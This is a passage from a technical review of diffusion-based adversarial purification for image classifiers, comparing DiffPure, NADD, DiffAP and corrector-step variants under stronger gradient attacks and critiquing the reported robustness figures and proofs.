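| Probability flow | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin dynamics | 87.36% | 38.54% |

Reverse noise appeared to add 31 points of robust accuracy while lowering standard accuracy by less than two points. The Langevin result suggests that injected noise is not enough by itself. Nie and colleagues attributed the Langevin method's weakness to its single noise level, which leaves the score network unprepared for perturbed inputs. They thought the probability flow was easier to attack because its fixed paths bring much less randomness into the defence. This hypothesis is about how hard the defence is to attack, and it could hold even if the reverse noise removed none of the perturbation.

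If randomness was the source of the benefit, more of it might help further. They tried drawing t* at random for each purification, from a range centred on 0.1:

| Range of t* | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 exactly | 89.02% | 70.64% ± 0.39 |
| 0.085 to 0.115 | 88.86% | 72.14% ± 1.45 |
| 0.075 to 0.125 | 88.04% | 69.21% ± 2.74 |

The narrow range gained 1.5 points, about the same as its spread between runs, and the wide range lost about as much. These results weakly support adding randomness of any kind.

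### Why the robustness figure fell

A robust accuracy of 70.64% was a striking result in 2022. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, scored 65.24% in the same test. Later evaluations of DiffPure, with the same type of classifier and the same size limit, gave lower numbers:

| Evaluation | Attack | Noise draws per gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
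| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | 20 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 10 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 48.93% |

*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar decline for a larger classifier, from 71.29% in the original paper to 51.13% in Lee and Kim's evaluation and 45.83% in its own.

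Approximate gradients were the largest cause. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, and a hundred passes through a diffusion network need more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which stores only the end of the path and solves a second stochastic equation that retraces the path and computes the gradient along the way. The method is exact for infinitely small steps. In their test on a Gaussian example with a known gradient, the error shrank with the step size. With a real network and finite steps, the gradient can be wrong enough to misdirect an attack.

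Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. The attacker denoises over the same range of noise levels as the defender, but in 20 large steps instead of 100, and backpropagates exactly through the shorter chain. This gives an accurate gradient of a slightly different purifier. Against PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate ones. Using only four surrogate steps weakened the attack, leaving robust accuracy at 62.93%.

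AutoAttack itself was another cause. Even with surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, 17 points more than against PGD with EOT. Liu and colleagues traced much of this kind of discrepancy to a flaw in AutoAttack's version for random defences. AutoAttack runs several attacks and keeps one final image from their results and the original input. The code counted an image as a successful attack if the defence misclassified it once.

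Because DiffPure is random, a single misclassification may be due to chance. It misclassifies about 11% of clean images on any given run, so AutoAttack could count an unaltered image as a successful attack and stop working on it. When the final test purified that image with fresh noise, the classifier would usually get it right, and the image would count as a successful defence even though it had never been attacked. Liu and colleagues changed the code to classify each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score dropped from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as the 55.96% they had measured with PGD.

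The original paper contained a hint of this flaw. Nie and colleagues noticed that the standard version of AutoAttack, designed for deterministic defences, sometimes reduced accuracy more than the version for random ones, and they reported the lower accuracy of the two. They also ran a common check for misleading gradients, an attack that uses no gradients. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 85.42%, well above its AutoAttack score, and they took this as evidence that gradients were not the problem. But randomness in the defence's outputs also hinders an attack that relies on those outputs, so its failure was weak evidence.

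The number of noise draws explains much of the variation in Liu and colleagues' results. They used exact gradients throughout, storing some intermediate results and recomputing the rest to save memory. An attack with one draw per gradient left DiffPure at 69.04%, and ten draws lowered that by 13 points. The further drop to 48.93% came from doubling the draws and taking ten times as many attack steps, so it can't be attributed to either change alone. Too few draws can't explain Nie and colleagues' original figure, because they had already used 20 and found no further decline beyond five. However, they ran that check with adjoint gradients, and averaging does not correct a gradient that is wrong in the same way each time.

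The correction reversed the ranking of DiffPure and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's tests at 8/255, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept 63.38% accuracy, almost 17 points more than DiffPure, even though it faced AutoAttack, the stronger attack for that kind of defence. Their results also contradicted a finding that purification and adversarial training work better together. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1, and 52.97% with t* = 0.2.

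The original result held up under the Euclidean limit of 0.5. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with the same attack that had sharply lowered accuracy at 8/255. This fits the calculation above, in which the perturbation is four noise standard deviations long under the Euclidean limit and ten under the 8/255 limit. The ImageNet figure also changed little, from 40.93% to 38.71%, but the new attack took only 20 steps on ImageNet.

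### What remained of the benefit from reverse noise

The stronger attacks also changed the comparison between samplers. In each row of this table, both samplers had the same forward noise and the size limit was 8/255:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | With reverse noise | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, t* = 0.1 | 70.64% | 39.86% | 30.8 |
| Lee and Kim, t* = 0.1 | 46.84% | 35.96% | 10.9 |
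| Lee and Kim, t* = 0.1, five reverse steps | 44.77% | 37.15% | 7.6 |
| Lee and Kim, t* = 0.2, five reverse steps | 50.43% | 51.29% | −0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, t* = 0.1, smaller diffusion model | 41.02% | 36.23% | 4.8 |

Most of the original 31-point gap arose because DiffPure was hard to attack with the tools of the time. Under the better attack, the noise-free version lost only about four points, while DiffPure lost 24. Even the remaining gap of 10.9 points may be too large, because Lee and Kim had exact gradients for the noise-free sampler but only surrogate gradients for DiffPure. Liu and colleagues used exact gradients for both and found a gap less than half as large.

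A benefit of five to ten points at t* = 0.1 still fits either account of reverse noise. The benefit disappeared in the five-step test at t* = 0.2, perhaps because enough forward noise makes reverse noise redundant. But five steps are few for a stochastic sampler, and the resulting loss of image quality could have cancelled a real gain. Lee and Kim found that extra reverse steps helped DDPM more than DDIM.

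In a side experiment, they attacked the DDPM purifier with gradients from DDIM, which contain no reverse noise. If reverse noise protected the classifier mainly by making gradients erratic, leaving it out of the gradients should have made the attack stronger. Instead, the attack was slightly weaker. Accuracy was 46.68% at t* = 0.1, compared with 44.77% when the attack used DDPM's own gradients. However, both attacks averaged over 20 draws, and neither could tailor a perturbation to the specific noise the defender would use.

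## NADD: extra noise at every reverse step

NADD (Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence) adds reverse noise on purpose, whereas DiffPure inherited its reverse noise from a sampler built to generate images. Nguyen and colleagues published NADD in January 2026 and combined the extra reverse noise with far more forward noise than earlier purifiers had used. They give two reasons for the extra noise, one from each side of the dispute. They write in one passage that reverse noise removes the perturbation, much as forward noise does, and in another that more noise helps in "deceiving white-box attacks", meaning attacks by someone who knows the whole defence.

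The reported robustness is good, but the published equations do not support the first reason. Under the equations as printed, a reverse step with added noise removes no more of a perturbation in Gaussian data than a noise-free step, and nearly all the forward noise disappears within three steps.

### Keeping the result near the input

To keep heavy forward noise from turning the image into one of another class, NADD steers it back towards the image that came in. Nguyen and colleagues consider three ways of steering. A classifier could push the image towards the class it predicts, but an attacked image misleads the classifier, which then pushes the wrong way. The purifier could instead keep its output within some distance of the input. GDMP's guidance does roughly this, and it tends to rebuild the perturbation along with the picture. Their own rule, the ring proximity condition, adds a minimum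 distance:

κ_min < distance from output to input < κ_max.

The output should be close enough to the input to keep its class but too far away to reproduce the perturbation. In the paper's two-dimensional drawing, the minimum distance excludes a sizeable part of the region around the input, but in thousands of dimensions the excluded part is negligible. With NADD's settings of κ_min = 0.75 and κ_max = 1.0, the excluded inner ball for a CIFAR-10 image holds about one part in 10³⁸⁴ of the outer ball's volume, so a point picked at random from the outer ball would practically never fall inside it.

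A worse difficulty arises during an attack, when the purifier's input is the attacked image. The distance between that image and the clean one is the length of the perturbation. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a full-size perturbation at the 8/255 limit has a length of 3.5, so a purifier that kept its output within 1.0 of the input could never return the clean image.

### The procedure

NADD runs on EDM, the family of diffusion models that Karras and colleagues designed, and takes at most 38 reverse steps. For CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 limit, it works as follows:

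1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming image x₀ until the noise has a standard deviation of 16.
2. Pick a random direction and a random radius between 0.75 and 1.0, and move that far from x₀. The resulting point, x̄ = x₀ + u, is the target for the whole run.
3. At each reverse step, from noise level t down to t′, make a copy of the current image with extra noise in it. Run the network on this copy to find the direction of the step.
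4. As long as t′ is above 0.585, mix this direction with one that leads to the target.
5. Below 0.585, continue without the pull until the noise level reaches zero, and classify the result.

DiffPure's usual forward noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a level of 0.34 on this scale, so NADD starts with nearly fifty times as much. That is enough to hide the perturbation even when it is measured as a pattern across the whole image. By that measure, the perturbation was ten standard deviations above the noise in DiffPure, but would be only about a fifth of one above it in NADD. The ImageNet settings are milder, with a forward level of 2.0 and a stop at 0.78.

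### The size of the added noise

The extra noise follows EDM's churn formula, in which each step raises the noise level by a fraction γ, equal to S_churn divided by the number of steps, up to a cap. Nguyen and colleagues set S_churn to 2 for all their main results. With 38 steps, γ is 0.053, so each step raises the noise level by about 5%. Because variances add, this requires new noise at √(1.053² − 1), or 0.33, times the current level.

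| S_churn | γ | Added noise, relative to the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 15.7 or more | 0.41 (the cap) | 1.0 |

The experiments went up to S_churn = 18, slightly past the point where a higher setting has any effect.

### Noise that only steers the step

The formula for the amount of noise is EDM's, but NADD's printed update uses the noise differently. Write y for the noisy copy of the current image x, and t̂ for the raised level (1 + γ)t. Leaving out the pull, and using the simplest solver, the two updates are:

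- EDM: x′ = y + (t′ − t̂) × (y − D(y; t̂)) / t̂
- NADD: x′ = x + (t′ − t) × (y − D(y; t)) / t

EDM replaces the image with the noisy copy and denoises it from the raised noise level, whereas NADD starts the step from the old image x and uses the noisy copy only to set the step's direction. NADD also gives the network the old noise level t, even though the copy is noisier than that.

Reverse noise shrinks a perturbation only through the extra denoising needed to remove that noise. As printed, NADD's step covers the same range of noise levels as a step with no reverse noise, so it does no extra denoising. For Gaussian data the denoiser is linear, so adding the same noise to a clean image and an attacked one shifts both steps by the same amount. The offset between the two images therefore shrinks exactly as it would have without the noise.

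The next table compares the two rules for one-dimensional Gaussian data with standard deviation 1. It gives the fraction of an offset that remains after the reverse process runs from a noise level of about 1 to zero on EDM's 38-step schedule, with each step solved accurately.

| S_churn | EDM's sampler | NADD as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| At the cap | 0.37 | 0.70 |

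Even with EDM's rule, S_churn = 2 would have little effect. Setting it to 8 comes close to the standard stochastic equation, which would leave 0.49.

The printed noise moves the point at which the network evaluates the image. Real denoisers are not linear, so this could increase or decrease how much of a perturbation survives on real images. The printed rule also puts less noise into the image than EDM's does. For a step from noise level 1 to 0.76 at S_churn = 2, it leaves fresh noise of 0.08 along a direction in which the data do not vary, while EDM's leaves 0.24.

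The difference may be a slip in the write-up. Nguyen and colleagues say their noise injection follows earlier stochastic samplers, citing EDM, so they may have used EDM's rule but printed a different one. However, the equations and the pseudocode agree with each other. They promise to release the code on publication, which would show which rule produced the results.

### How much forward noise survives the pull

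The pull has a much larger effect than the reverse noise. Substituting its formula into the update gives

x′ = (1 − w) × (ordinary step) + w × x̄.

Each pulled step therefore replaces a share w of the image with the target, where w = ((t′ − t_min) / t_max)^β. Here t_min and t_max are the lowest and highest levels on the schedule, and β is 0.03 for this setting. Such a small exponent keeps w close to 1. If NADD uses EDM's default t_max of 80, w is about 0.95 at level 16 and 0.86 at the stop. A lower t_max would increase w.

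With weights like these, the forward noise fades within a few steps. The first pulled step keeps about 5% of the ordinary step and takes the rest from the target, which cuts the noise from 16 to about 0.7. The second step cuts it to about 0.03, and the third to 0.002. The perturbation changes each pixel value by 0.063 on the same scale, so the forward noise is smaller than the perturbation after two steps. In the ten or so pulled steps left before the stop, the network receives noise levels from about 9 down to about 1, although the image has almost no noise in it.

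The pull also brings back the perturbation, because its target is the incoming image, which contains the full perturbation, plus u. Unless the denoiser counteracts this, at least 96% of the perturbation is back in the image by the time the pull ends. The random offset u hides very little of it. With a length of 1.0 spread over 3,072 values, u adds noise of only 0.018 per value, less than a third of the size of the perturbation.

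The pull would leave more noise in the image if its formula divided by the whole current noise level t, as the slope of a straight line to a target at noise level zero does. NADD's formula divides only by the length of the current step, t − t′, so a pull with full weight covers the entire distance in one step. With division by t, the forward noise would decrease in line with the schedule, and the image at the stop would be roughly the input plus Gaussian noise at the stop level. The equation, the pseudocode and the proof all divide by t − t′. The reported robustness nevertheless makes the version with t more plausible, because dividing by t − t′ would leave so little randomness in the defence that exact gradients should defeat it easily.

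In both versions, the strong forward noise does not hide the perturbation as it appears to. The argument for forward noise relies on the rule that processing two noisy images in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. This argument applies only if the purifier receives no information about the input except through the noisy image. NADD also uses the input in the target, where only u covers the perturbation. The steps from the stop level down to zero then have to remove the perturbation, and they resemble ordinary purification that starts at a noise level of about 0.6.

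### Results against each attack

Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD with stronger attack methods than the original DiffPure evaluation used. EDM's short reverse process let them compute exact gradients through the whole purifier. On CIFAR-10, their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws. They measured robust accuracy on 512 images and ran each configuration with seven random seeds.

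The table compares NADD with DiffPure and a defence that Lee and Kim proposed in their evaluation paper. That defence purifies an image eight times, with little forward noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. The classifiers have the same design in every row, but the adversarially trained classifier under the Euclidean limit had extra training data.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Limit | Standard accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
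|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8/255 | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Eight-pass purifier | 8/255 | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| NADD | 8/255 | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | Euclidean, 0.5 | 91.41% | 79.45% | 81.70% |
| Eight-pass purifier | Euclidean, 0.5 | 90.16% | 83.59% | 86.48% |
| NADD | Euclidean, 0.5 | 93.26% | 85.30% | 81.03% |
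| Adversarial training | Euclidean, 0.5 | 91.79% | 85.05% | 78.80% |

The lower of a defence's two attack scores is the better measure of its robustness. At 8/255, NADD's lower score is 59.52%, which is 3.7 points above the eight-pass purifier's. The real lead could be larger, because Lee and Kim attacked their own defence with approximate gradients. NADD is almost four points behind adversarial training, whose lower score is 63.38%. Nguyen and colleagues write that NADD outperforms adversarial training under AutoAttack. That is true, but AutoAttack is the weaker of the two attacks against NADD and the stronger against adversarial training. With a larger classifier, NADD reached 60.01%, against 66.56% for the best adversarially trained one.

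The order changes under the Euclidean limit. NADD has the highest PGD score of the purifiers, but AutoAttack lowers its score to 81.03%, below the eight-pass purifier's worst result of 83.59%. AutoAttack is usually weaker than PGD against random purifiers, partly because of the flaw that Liu and colleagues found in its code. *ADBM* suggests that randomness in the defence may also disrupt how AutoAttack adjusts its step size. AutoAttack still beat PGD here, which suggests that the PGD attack on NADD under this limit could have been stronger.

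Against BPDA with EOT at 8/255, NADD scored 85.24%, the highest in the paper's comparison. The comparison uses a single-pass version of Lee and Kim's method, which scored 82.31%. Their full eight-pass defence had scored 88.40% against the same kind of attack.

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 76.23% standard accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. They list the previous best, Lee and Kim's 42.15%, as an AutoAttack result, but Lee and Kim measured it using PGD with EOT. On CIFAR-10 at the pixel limit, NADD scored 11.6 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a two-point lead across different attacks does not establish a record. The 44.23% may be mislabelled, since Nguyen and colleagues mention a 20-step PGD attack for ImageNet when describing their experiments. If that attack produced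 it, the comparison is fair, but they name AutoAttack in the abstract, the table and the discussion. The gain in standard accuracy, nearly five points over DiffPure, doesn't depend on the attack.

### What a plain EDM purifier achieves

NADD differs from DiffPure in using a newer diffusion model, a different sampler, more forward noise, a pull towards the input and its own form of reverse noise. The obvious control is an EDM purifier without the pull, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report one at their main settings.

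Liu and colleagues had already tested something close to it. They added forward noise at level 0.5, ran EDM's sampler for 50 network evaluations, and attacked with 20 steps of PGD and ten noise draws per gradient:

| Plain EDM purifier on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reverse noise | 87.99% | 60.45% | 75.49% |
| S_churn = 6 | 86.43% | 62.50% | 76.86% |

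DiffPure kept 55.96% under the same attack at 8/255, so replacing only the diffusion model and sampler gained four to seven points. This accounts for part of NADD's lead over DiffPure, though the attack was weaker than the one NADD faced. DiffPure lost another seven points when Liu and colleagues strengthened the attack to 200 steps and 20 draws. If plain EDM lost as much, it would score somewhat below NADD, but nobody has reported that test.

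The same two rows also isolate the effect of reverse noise better than anything in the NADD paper, because they differ only in the churn setting. Each step added noise of about half the current level, over nearly the whole reverse process. Robust accuracy rose by 2.05 points under the pixel limit, which is 21 of the 1,024 test images, and by 1.37 points under the Euclidean limit. Standard accuracy fell by 1.56 points. The gains were small compared with the five-to-ten-point difference in DiffPure, and the loss on clean images was almost as large.

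### Changing one setting at a time

Nguyen and colleagues ran four series of experiments, each varying one part of NADD on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT. They started from a forward level of 16, a stop level of 0.585 and no reverse noise, and plotted how accuracy changed relative to the lowest setting in each series.

More reverse noise substantially raised robust accuracy under the pixel limit. Under the Euclidean limit the gains were smaller, and accuracy soon began to fall as S_churn increased. Standard accuracy fell throughout. The gains probably differ because the Euclidean attack leaves less room for improvement. In the main results, it lowers NADD's accuracy by eight points, while the pixel-limited PGD attack lowers it by 31. When an attack does so little damage, the harm from removing detail from every image can easily outweigh the protection that extra noise provides.

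The paper recommends S_churn = 8 for Euclidean attacks and 2 for pixel-limited ones, which conflicts with its finding that more noise helped against pixel-limited attacks and soon hurt against Euclidean ones. It may have swapped the two values. The table of settings for the main results lists 2 for every dataset and limit, which matches neither version. If 8 is the best value under the pixel limit, the 59.52% result used a quarter of it. The main results therefore used little reverse noise, so they are poor evidence that heavy reverse noise drives NADD's robustness.

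The stop level had the clearest effect. When the pull continued to zero noise, robust accuracy was close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model was rebuilding the perturbation, which matches the arithmetic above and Lee and Kim's earlier finding with GDMP. Stopping the pull at a higher noise level improved robustness under the pixel limit, but under the Euclidean limit it helped only up to a level of 0.434. Higher stop levels also lowered standard accuracy, so Nguyen and colleagues chose levels that kept it above 90%.

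They varied the forward noise from 0.5 to 32. Robust accuracy rose up to 16 and then declined, while standard accuracy hardly changed. They take the stable standard accuracy as evidence that the pull lets a purifier tolerate much more noise, but one would also expect it if the pull discards the noise. The early part of the rise can be explained by the stop level of 0.585. The lowest setting, 0.5, is below that level, so it has no pull and is plain purification at level 0.5. Higher settings pass through the stop level and begin the last stretch there, with slightly more denoising to do. The arithmetic does not explain why accuracy keeps improving all the way to 16, which is another hint that the code and the equations may differ.

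Finally, they moved the ring outwards while keeping its width at 0.25. Robustness improved until κ_max reached somewhere between 0.4 and 1.0, and standard accuracy began to fall beyond 1.0. The paper suggests a κ_max of about 0.5 to 0.6 for pixel-limited attacks, but the main results use 1.0.

### What the theorem proves

NADD comes with a theorem about the distance between the input x and the image at the moment the pull stops. It assumes an exact denoiser and has two parts. In the first, every weight must satisfy

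w ≥ 1 − κ_max / (2 √(2Δ) × T × √(log(2N/δ*))),

where T is the forward noise level, N the number of steps, and Δ the longest step divided by T/N. The image then lies within κ_max of the input with probability at least 1 − δ*. The second part requires κ_min to be below 1/(2√(2π)N). The weights can then be chosen so that the image lies at least κ_min from the input with probability at least 1/(2√(2π)N).

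NADD's settings do not meet these conditions. With 38 steps, a forward level of 16, κ_max = 1.0 and a probability of 95%, the first part needs weights of at least 0.99, even if all steps are equally long, but the schedule gives 0.86 to 0.95. The second part needs κ_min below 0.0052, about 140 times smaller than NADD's 0.75, and it guarantees the minimum distance in only about one run in 190. The proof also uses a separate choice of weights for each part, so it does not show that any single schedule keeps the image inside the ring.

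The proof has deeper problems. It treats each solver step as a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, although without reverse noise the step is a fixed function of the current image. It also bounds the length of a Gaussian vector with an inequality that holds only for a single Gaussian number. In 3,072 dimensions, such a vector is typically about fourteen times longer than the bound allows at the 95% setting above. The random offset u, which is supposed to place the image in the ring, drops out of the calculation. The general idea behind the first part still holds, because a pull of full weight moves the image exactly onto the target, but showing this doesn't require a theorem.

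Reverse noise does not help the argument. Nguyen and colleagues prove the case without it, then remark that raising the weights would restore the same bound when the sampler does inject noise, because the stronger pull would offset the disturbance.

Even a flawless proof would not establish robustness. The input x may be an attacked image, and then staying close to x means staying close to the perturbation. A purifier that returned every image unchanged would satisfy the first part.

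### Attacks designed for NADD

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understands NADD might tailor perturbations to weaknesses in its noise or its pull, and they leave such attacks to future research. Their PGD attack was already adapted to NADD in that it used gradients through the whole defence, but it did not exploit the method's structure.

The arithmetic of the pull suggests one way to do that. If the image at the stop depends almost entirely on the input rather than the forward noise, an attacker can skip the steps before the stop. The shortened chain has about 15 steps instead of nearly 30, so each gradient takes less computation, which leaves room for more attack steps or more noise draws. For the version of the pull that preserves noise, the attacker would add Gaussian noise at the stop level and start from there. This is another form of Lee and Kim's surrogate process,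 and it should work well if the analysis is right.

NADD's 59.52% comes from its designers' own tests, and no independent re-evaluation appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides suitable tools for one: it computes exact gradients for random, multi-step purifiers and includes controlled checks on the effect of their randomness. It describes such purifiers as particularly vulnerable once an attacker computes the gradients accurately. NADD has already been tested with exact gradients, so a fall as large as DiffPure's seems less likely.

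## Random sampling and corrector steps: other ways to add reverse noise

NADD's main results used little reverse noise, whereas random sampling replaces all the noise in the image at every step. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a defence called DiffAP and reports a lead of more than 20 points over earlier purifiers. However, that lead was measured under a weak attack, and DiffAP also feeds the input image back into the purifier. The corrector step changes only the reverse noise, so the effect of that noise is easier to isolate.

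### Three updates on one scale

As before, D is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, σ and σ′ are the current and next noise levels, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The three updates are:

- DDIM: x′ = D + σ′ × (x − D)/σ
- DDPM: x′ = D + σ′ × [ (σ′/σ) × (x − D)/σ + √(1 − σ′²/σ²) × z ]
- Random sampling: x′ = D + σ′ × z

DDIM keeps only old noise, DDPM mixes old and new noise, and random sampling uses only new noise. Zhang and colleagues measure the mixture by k, the share of the noise variance that is new. This share is 0 for DDIM and 1 for random sampling, the maximum for this family of samplers.

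For DDPM, k equals 1 − σ′²/σ², so it depends on the step size. In a five-step run that starts after 200 forward steps, k rises from 40% at the first step to 73% at the last step that adds noise. If DDPM moves one level at a time, k is about 2% near level 100. Random sampling replaces all the noise regardless of step size.

With small steps and an exact score, DDIM and DDPM produce the correct distribution of images, but random sampling does not. D is an average of the possible clean images, so it varies less than they do. Random sampling restores the noise but not this lost variation, and every further step averages again. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, the five-step run gives:

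| Sampler | Share of an offset that remains | Output variance (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| DDPM | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Random sampling | 0.39 | 0.53 |

By this calculation, random sampling removes the most perturbation, even when the attacker knows every draw, but it also removes nearly half the variation that the images should have. With 100 steps over the same range, less than a millionth of either the offset or the genuine detail would remain along this direction.

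### Mediator guidance

DiffAP therefore has to put the detail back. It starts from 1,000 forward steps, which leave 0.6% of the image's contrast, and steers the reverse process towards the incoming image. In GDMP, which steers towards a noised copy of the input, the difference between two unrelated noise draws enters the correction. Zhang and colleagues compare the input with D instead. They call D the mediator variable, and correct it before adding the new noise:

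D ← D − R × (gradient of the distance between D and the input).

When the distance is the sum of squared differences, this amounts to

D ← (1 − 2R) × D + 2R × input.

The guidance blends the input into the predicted image. DiffAP applies this correction at every second step. The paper does not give the value of the constant R.

With the guidance, DiffAP keeps 95.90% accuracy on clean images, close to that of the classifier with no defence. Without it, accuracy falls to about 10% as the forward noise grows, no better than guessing. Almost nothing of the image survives the forward noise, so practically all the information the classifier uses to reach 95.90% must come through the guidance.

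As in GDMP and NADD, the guidance can bring back the perturbation, and Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, warn that it may even strengthen it. Only one denoising step remains to remove any perturbation that returns at the last guided step. In the ten-step version of DiffAP, that final step starts from noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 per pixel value, as in DiffPure. In the 100-step version, it starts from 0.04, which is less than the 0.063 perturbation of a full-size attack at the 8/255 limit.

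### The comparison of samplers

Zhang and colleagues tested the samplers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 steps of PGD and five noise draws per gradient. In one experiment at the 8/255 limit, they raised k from 0 to 1, with 200 forward steps and five reverse steps. Robust accuracy rose with k across this range, and they concluded that robustness is almost proportional to the sampler's randomness.

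Their appendix gives a different result for purifiers without guidance. Random sampling gained robustness fastest as the forward noise increased, but accuracy under attack peaked at about 160 forward steps, and by 200 steps DDIM was ahead. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to falling standard accuracy, which was lowest for the most random sampler. Lee and Kim had also found no benefit from reverse noise at 200 forward steps and five reverse steps. The experiment on k used the same settings, so it presumably included guidance, although the paper does not say so.

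The main results compare DiffAP with DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion, another guided purifier. The guided methods all start from 1,000 forward steps. In the "normal" attack, the attacker uses as many forward steps as the defender. In the attack Zhang and colleagues call "asynchronous", the attacker uses only 100.

| Defence, limit 8/255 | Reverse steps | Standard accuracy | Normal attack | Asynchronous attack |
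|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 91.21% | 54.10% | 54.10% |
| GDMP | 100 | 83.01% | 80.27% | 45.12% |
| MimicDiffusion | 100 | 85.16% | 83.59% | 59.57% |
| DiffAP | 100 | 95.90% | 91.02% | 82.23% |
| DiffAP | 10 | 95.90% | 92.77% | 83.98% |

The claimed advantage of more than 20 points is the gap to MimicDiffusion in the last column, 22.7 or 24.4 points depending on the number of steps. The two defences differ in guidance as well as sampler, so the gap does not measure the contribution of random sampling alone.

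### Whether the attack followed the guidance

Against a defence like DiffAP, the useful gradient runs through the guidance. An attacker who leaves the guidance out has only the gradient through the noisy image, which gives almost no information about how the input affects the label. After 1,000 forward steps, the perturbation in that image has a total length of about 0.02, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any direction.

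Zhang and colleagues point out that MimicDiffusion's code assumes an attacker who does not know the guidance. In one set of experiments they ran attacks both with and without it, and including it made the attacks stronger. Against these stronger attacks, at 1,000 forward steps, random sampling led DDPM by nearly ten points, and DDIM hardly protected the classifier. This gap between random sampling and DDPM is the paper's best evidence for random sampling itself. But the paper does not say which kind of attack produced the main results in the table above.

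The asynchronous attack gives a reason to suspect incomplete gradients. An attacker normally does best by imitating the defence closely, but an imitation with a tenth of the forward noise lowered GDMP's accuracy by 35 points more than a closer imitation did, and MimicDiffusion's by 24 points more. The closer imitation probably gave almost no usable gradient because its noise hid the image, which was still visible at the lower noise level.

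Other comparisons also suggest a weak attack. GDMP's 80.27% is about twice the 40.97% that Liu and colleagues measured with exact gradients, though the settings of GDMP differed. DiffPure's 54.10% is seven points above Lee and Kim's figure, even though DiffPure has no guidance for the attack to leave out. The attacker averaged over only five draws and denoised in five large steps, and Lee and Kim had already shown that an attack is weaker when it imitates DiffPure with too few steps. Under the Euclidean limit of 0.5, MimicDiffusion scored slightly higher under attack than on clean images.

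In *DiffBreak*, Kassis lists gradients through guidance as one part of a reliable attack on purifiers. DiffAP's ten-step version needs only ten network evaluations, so computing the exact gradient through the whole process, including guidance, should take much less memory than for DiffPure. Until someone does this, 83.98% is a loose upper bound.

### Corrector steps

A corrector adds reverse noise without lowering the noise level. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced it alongside their stochastic equation, as the second half of a predictor-corrector sampler. The predictor is an ordinary reverse step from one noise level to the next. The corrector then stays at the new level and makes a random move guided by the score:

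x ← x + h × ∇ log p(x; σ) + √(2h) × z.

The step size h sets both how far the score moves the sample and how much fresh noise is added. As in the stochastic equation, the effects of the two cancel at the correct distribution if h is small, so with an exact score the corrector changes only an incorrect distribution.

For Gaussian data with standard deviation s, one corrector step multiplies an offset by 1 − h/(s² + σ²). With s = σ = 1 and h = 0.1, it removes 5% of the offset and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. If s is 4, it removes only 0.6%, so corrector steps are also weak against offsets in directions where the data varies widely.

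Liu and colleagues added a corrector to DiffPure because they expected more randomness to give more robustness. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and ten noise draws per gradient:

| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | 89.26% | 55.96% | 75.78% |
| With corrector | 85.25% | 59.77% | 74.22% |

The corrector gained 3.8 points under the pixel limit and lost 1.6 under the Euclidean limit, and it lowered standard accuracy by four points. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop under the Euclidean limit to the damage to clean images, which probably also explains NADD's similar pattern. With a diffusion model they had fine-tuned on adversarial perturbations, the corrector gained 3.1 points under the pixel limit and nothing under the Euclidean limit, and again lowered standard accuracy by about four points.

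They read the gain as support for their view that randomness makes these defences robust, but the corrector also shrinks the perturbation, so the gain fits the other explanation too. Their appendix gives no step size, so readers cannot compare the gain with the amount of noise added.

### Noise that depends on the input

Several recent methods vary the noise from one image to the next, or within an image. Most of them change the forward noise.

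Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, start from the observation that a single noise level is too high for some images and too low for others. Their method, SSNI, estimates the score of each incoming image at several low noise levels and takes the length of the average. Attacked images tend to have longer scores than clean ones. SSNI converts the length ℓ into a number of forward steps:

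t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − μ)/τ)).

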